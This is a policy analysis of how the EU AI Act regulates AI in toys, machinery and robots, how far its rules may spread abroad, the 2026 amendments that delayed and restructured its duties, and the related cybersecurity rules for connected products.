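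Makers covered by Section A do not need a separate AI assessment. For example, the body that assesses a lift under the lift law also checks the AI requirements. A maker can assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards for both the product and the AI requirements. Until the AI standards exist, it has to pay an outside body. Under the European Union's 2024 text, the identification number of any outside body involved must follow the CE marking. A buyer in a country without its own rules could use that number to tell an outside assessment from a maker's own declaration.

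### A forecast from 2022

Two years before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* which parts of it would spread abroad. They worked from the Commission's first draft, which already covered toys, machinery and medical devices. They expected the rules for these products to spread through the products themselves, as long as the requirements were new.

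Their reasoning adds buyers' preferences to the earlier comparison between *c* × *q*, the extra safety cost in lax markets, and *F*, the cost of a second version. Customers abroad may prefer a product that meets European rules, or like it less if it does fewer things. If *R* is the resulting gain or loss in revenue, one version is the better choice when

*c* × *q* < *F* + *R*

In the earlier example of a toy's software feature, *c* × *q* was $100,000 and *F* was $50,000, so the maker preferred two versions. It would make only the European version if buyers in lax markets paid more than $1 extra per toy for it, but they would have to know about that version and trust it.

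Siegmann and Anderljung also explain why *F* may be large even for software. A chat filter is easy to switch off, but some requirements affect the early stages of development, such as the choice of training data. A company that wants a cheaper version for other markets then has to split its work at the start, which they call "early forking", and maintain two systems. They therefore expected requirements for risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity to spread more easily than a notice telling users they are talking to a machine, which a company can leave out elsewhere.

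The EU's market size counts against the forecast. They estimate the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. A maker whose sales matched the 15% share would sell between five and six units elsewhere for each one in the EU, which would make *q* large.

| Part of the Act | Forecast of spread through products | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in toys, machinery and medical devices | Likely | Duties start in August 2028 |
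| AI for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Credit scoring and government uses | Unlikely, because suppliers are mostly regional | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Notices about chatbots and AI-made content | Likely for some | In force since August 2026 |
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | Mostly unlikely | In force since February 2025 |

Nobody can test the forecast for products yet, because no toymaker or robot maker has had to comply with the rules. One of its assumptions already looks dated. Siegmann and Anderljung expected little effect on Chinese companies because China's dominant technology firms sold mostly at home and its exports to Europe consisted more of physical goods than of software. But humanoid robots combine the two, and the Chinese robot maker Unitree earned more than two-fifths of its 2025 revenue abroad.

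### What other countries and firms did

They also expected other countries to adopt similar laws, especially those that trade heavily with Europe, and thought the American federal government would be the hardest to influence. South Korea is the clearest evidence for their prediction. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, medical devices, hiring and loans include risk management, human oversight and documentation.

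But the Korean law is much milder. It has no general list of product laws like the European annex, so it does not single out toys or factory machines. It only encourages companies to seek certification in advance. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A European company that breaks the high-risk rules will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

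Korean politicians had been proposing AI laws since 2020, before the Commission published its draft, so the Korean law's resemblance to the EU's does not prove copying. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledged that two governments may write similar laws because they are responding to the same problem. Vietnam, whose AI law took effect in March 2026, also sorts AI by risk and requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and has no penalties. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it the following year. The United States still has no comparable federal law, as the forecast suggested.

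So far, companies have mainly had to respond to the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a European code of practice for these models, and Meta refused. The signatories had already published safety policies that partly overlapped with the code, so it is hard to attribute changes in their practices outside the EU to it.

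### The 2026 amendments

The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act and reduce companies' administrative burden, according to Manis (2026), in *Bilanciare competitività e tutele nel Digital Omnibus sull'Intelligenza artificiale*. Negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026, but a disagreement over the list of product laws delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached one in early May. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The EU published the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

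| | Act of 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in toys, lifts and medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, including robots | Act applies directly from 2 August 2027 | Similar duties in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars | Through the rules for cars | Unchanged |

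The amendments also clarify that AI serving only convenience, efficiency or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That condition does not mention property, so a household robot's navigation software seems to fall outside the high-risk rules if its failure could damage only furniture. The software would not be excluded on this ground if the robot could fall on a child.

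A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a product model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A toymaker therefore has a reason to launch its chatbot toys in July 2028, much as Jordanian traders hurried cars through customs. It may also hesitate to replace a faulty language model with a safer one if the authorities treat the replacement as a significant change.

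The changes also tightened the Act. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can easily be made to create such material.

### Machinery and the unions' warning

The European Union moved machinery from Section A of the annex to Section B. No product was automatically high-risk before the move, although trade unions describe it as the end of automatic high-risk status. AI in a machine can still be high-risk under the same two conditions, but that classification no longer triggers the Act's own duties. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

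Until then, a maker of AI-controlled machines has to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, but no law imposes the AI Act's specific duties on it. Those duties would originally have begun in August 2027, so the change delays them by one year if the Commission is on time. If it is late, the gap will last longer, because the original duties will not apply in the meantime. The Commission's record gives some reason for concern, since the Act required its guidelines on high-risk AI by February 2026 and they were still a draft in May.

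industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, warned that the change could let some high-impact uses escape stricter oversight and leave workers with a weaker, more fragmented safety framework. It wants workers to take part in designing and introducing AI systems. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, who represent the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record exists to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

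The duty to keep such records is one of those the Commission must transfer, so a forklift sold in early 2028 may lack them. Makers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They also fear that a narrower future definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking, which the current definition includes because preventing a collision is plainly a safety function.

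The list of duties to be transferred also supports the unions' position. It covers design requirements, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but not the duties of those who use high-risk AI, including an employer's duty to tell workers before introducing it. Employers still have general obligations under EU workplace safety law, and the AI Act's separate rules on software that manages workers remain but will take effect later.

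### Why Europe loosened the rules

The official explanation, given in the European Union's text, is that the standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the Act. There is good evidence for this. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, and they did not. Without standards, makers cannot assess their own products, and too few outside bodies may be ready to do it for them.

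Late standards explain the new dates, but a postponement alone would have dealt with that delay. For machinery, the text gives a different reason, which is possible overlap between the Act and the Machinery Regulation. Companies had complained about this, and it fits the change better. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* cites a European Investment Bank report in which 62% of EU firms named fragmented regulation and compliance problems as barriers to investment and export growth. That figure concerns regulation in general, and the AI Act's product rules had not yet cost anyone much.

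Estimates of the future cost predate the law. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission expected compliance to add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and that an earlier study put the figure as high as 17%. For a robot maker that spends $5 million on its AI, compliance would add $300,000 to $850,000. Spread over 5,000 robots, that is $60 to $170 each, or up to 4% of the price of an R1. A start-up that sells 100 robots would have to recover $3,000 to $8,500 on each. As with lead tests for wooden toys, small makers have the best case for relief.

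Political pressure for lighter rules was also strong. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's lag behind the United States and China, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, links the language of the amendments to Draghi's report but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the wider programme of deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far.

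Chinese price competition is a weaker explanation for the delay and the machinery change, because the AI Act also binds Chinese makers that sell in Europe. The recitals that justify both changes do not mention cheap imports. European makers could still lose sales in countries with laxer rules, and Draghi's worries about competitiveness include China. Chinese competition is therefore part of the background, but there is no sign that it decided the outcome.

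Imports matter more if the rules go unenforced. Machinery makers' associations, including Germany's VDMA, have called for less regulation of AI in machines and for stricter checks on imported machines, so that foreign rivals have to meet the same rules. Stricter checks are a reasonable demand because customs officers inspect few imports. If inspectors enforce a rule only against the makers they can easily reach, those makers have good reason to ask for its removal. Better enforcement would then help keep the rule in place and protect the people who work with the machines.

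American pressure seems an unlikely explanation for the amendments. Vice President JD Vance did warn in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that August President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. But these complaints were mainly about technology platforms, and American companies sell few humanoids. The amendments gave relief to forklift makers, while giving the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine the companies it supervises, including those that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. American pressure would more likely have led to relief for those companies.

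### Security rules for connected products

The 2026 amendments left the Cyber Resilience Act largely unchanged. The act applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with or without AI, though cars have their own security rules. From 11 December 2027, when the act's main requirements take effect, makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, fix new ones without delay, and provide free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Breaching these requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

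Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, even if the product was already on sale before that date. Had this rule been in force when researchers disclosed the Unitree flaw in 2025, it would have applied only if someone had used the flaw in an attack. The duty to fix such flaws would cover it from December 2027.

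Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers can assess most products themselves. Connected toys that talk or film are on a stricter list, so their makers need an outside assessment unless they follow recognised standards. The assessment covers hacking but not what the toy says to a child. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

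Security updates are more likely to spread abroad with the product than most of the AI Act's duties. Once a maker has written a fix for robots in Madrid, sending it to robots in Nairobi costs almost nothing, and buyers there have no reason to prefer the unfixed version. But the 24-hour warning goes to European authorities, so Kenyan officials may not hear about an attack unless the maker or a European agency tells them.
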